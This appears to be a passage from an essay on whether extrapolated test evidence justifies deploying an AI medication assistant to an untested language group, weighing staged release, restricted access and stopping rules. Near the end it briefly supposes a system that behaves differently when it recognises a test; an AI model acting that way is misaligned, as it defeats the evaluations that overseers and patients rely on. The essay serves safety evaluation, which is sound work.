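Developers could never release a model if they had to test every input first, because users will always send something new. The gap in testing for Group D is easy to notice because the group has a name, but Groups A to C also contain rare medicines and unusual combinations of illnesses that are missing from the 2,700 test items. The developer accepts extrapolation to those cases without much thought.

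Delaying deployment can harm people who would have used the system. Suppose that Yoruba speakers who can't reach a pharmacist make an unsafe decision 8% of the time without the assistant. If the assistant lowered that rate to 5%, excluding them would be more dangerous than including them. But the developer has to measure the rate without the assistant too, since participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment did worse with language models than with their usual resources.

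*Staged release* means giving a system to a small group first and expanding access as results come in, which produces the data that the extrapolation lacked. The developer could offer the assistant to a few Yoruba speakers, have a pharmacist check every answer before it reaches them to protect patients, and stop if three of the first 30 answers are unsafe. This rule would stop the release about 96% of the time if the true failure rate is 20%, but only about 6% of the time if the rate is 3%. Passing this check would not establish that the rate is below 5%, so the pharmacist should keep checking answers until the developer has enough conversations for the larger test.

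*Restricted use* limits what people can do with a system, or who can do it. OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first, and later to more people for defensive work. For GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi notes that OpenAI gave access with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller group it had approved separately. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users OpenAI has flagged as possibly high-risk. The medication assistant's developer could restrict answers by topic, letting the assistant explain in Yoruba what a medicine is for but not recommend a dose. The developer could also use an assessor and have the assistant answer only within the predictably valid region, if that region is still predictably valid in Yoruba.

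### The case against

Early users may differ from later ones. Suppose the first Yoruba-speaking users are volunteers from a university clinic, mostly young and taking one medicine each, and the assistant fails in 3% of their conversations. Later users are older and take several medicines, and it fails in 10% of theirs. If the later users account for 80% of the eventual Yoruba conversations, group D's failure rate will be 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.6%, and the overall rate will be 1.38%. Even hundreds of conversations from the first stage would still have supported expansion, because they came from the early users.

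Choosing the first users at random from everyone who wants access would remove some of this bias, but the sample would still miss people who later hear of the assistant or start using it for something new. Attackers also have a reason to behave well while the first stage is closely monitored and wait until the developer relaxes its checks. Expert testers, such as those who got early access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities, are good at finding failures, but their results aren't an estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter one.

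Staged release also assumes that small warnings come before large harms. Barnett and Thiergart identify a similar assumption in plans to stop development when a model shows an early sign of a dangerous ability. These plans work only if the gap between the sign and the danger is large enough, and nobody has a method for predicting that gap. The medication assistant might make mistakes about minor side effects before it makes a fatal one, or its first serious mistake might be fatal.

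Some deployment decisions can't be reversed. A company can switch off a chatbot, but if it publishes the model's parameters, other people will keep copies. Harm can also be permanent, as when a patient dies. When a failure could be irreversible and affect many people at once, data from the first stage of deployment arrive too late to prevent it, so the evidence has to be good enough before anyone gets access.

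After a launch, customers depend on the system and withdrawing it costs money, so the developer may interpret ambiguous results more generously than it would have beforehand. This would be harder to do if the developer wrote down the rule for stopping before launch and gave someone outside the product team the power to apply it.

### When extrapolated evidence is enough

Extrapolated evidence is enough when the decision would be the same anywhere in the plausible range. If the release limit were 7% instead of 1.2%, the developer could release the assistant without any assumption about group D's failure rate, since even the worst case of 5.95% would be under the limit. When the decision does depend on where in the range the true value falls, extrapolated evidence can still be enough if the method has predicted several withheld groups at least as far away, failures are mild and easy to correct,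 and somebody would notice them quickly. An assistant that recommends doses does not meet those conditions, though one that only told Yoruba speakers when local pharmacies were open might.

More often, such evidence can inform a decision but can't settle it. The developer can use the 3% estimate to work out that a test of 59 conversations is too small and one of 624 is about right. The developer can also use it to decide which untested group to examine first, where to assign reviewers, and how many pharmacists a cautious first stage would need.

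The developer should disregard a reassuring estimate if the method has failed on withheld groups at a similar distance, or has not been tested on such groups. The same applies if the distance measure ignores a difference that could matter, if the system may behave differently when it recognises a test, or if the claim is that a catastrophic failure will never happen. In any of these cases, the developer should assume that group D's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and either test the group or keep it out of the release. An alarming estimate from an equally doubtful method can still be worth acting on if the only consequence is running a few hundred more test conversations.
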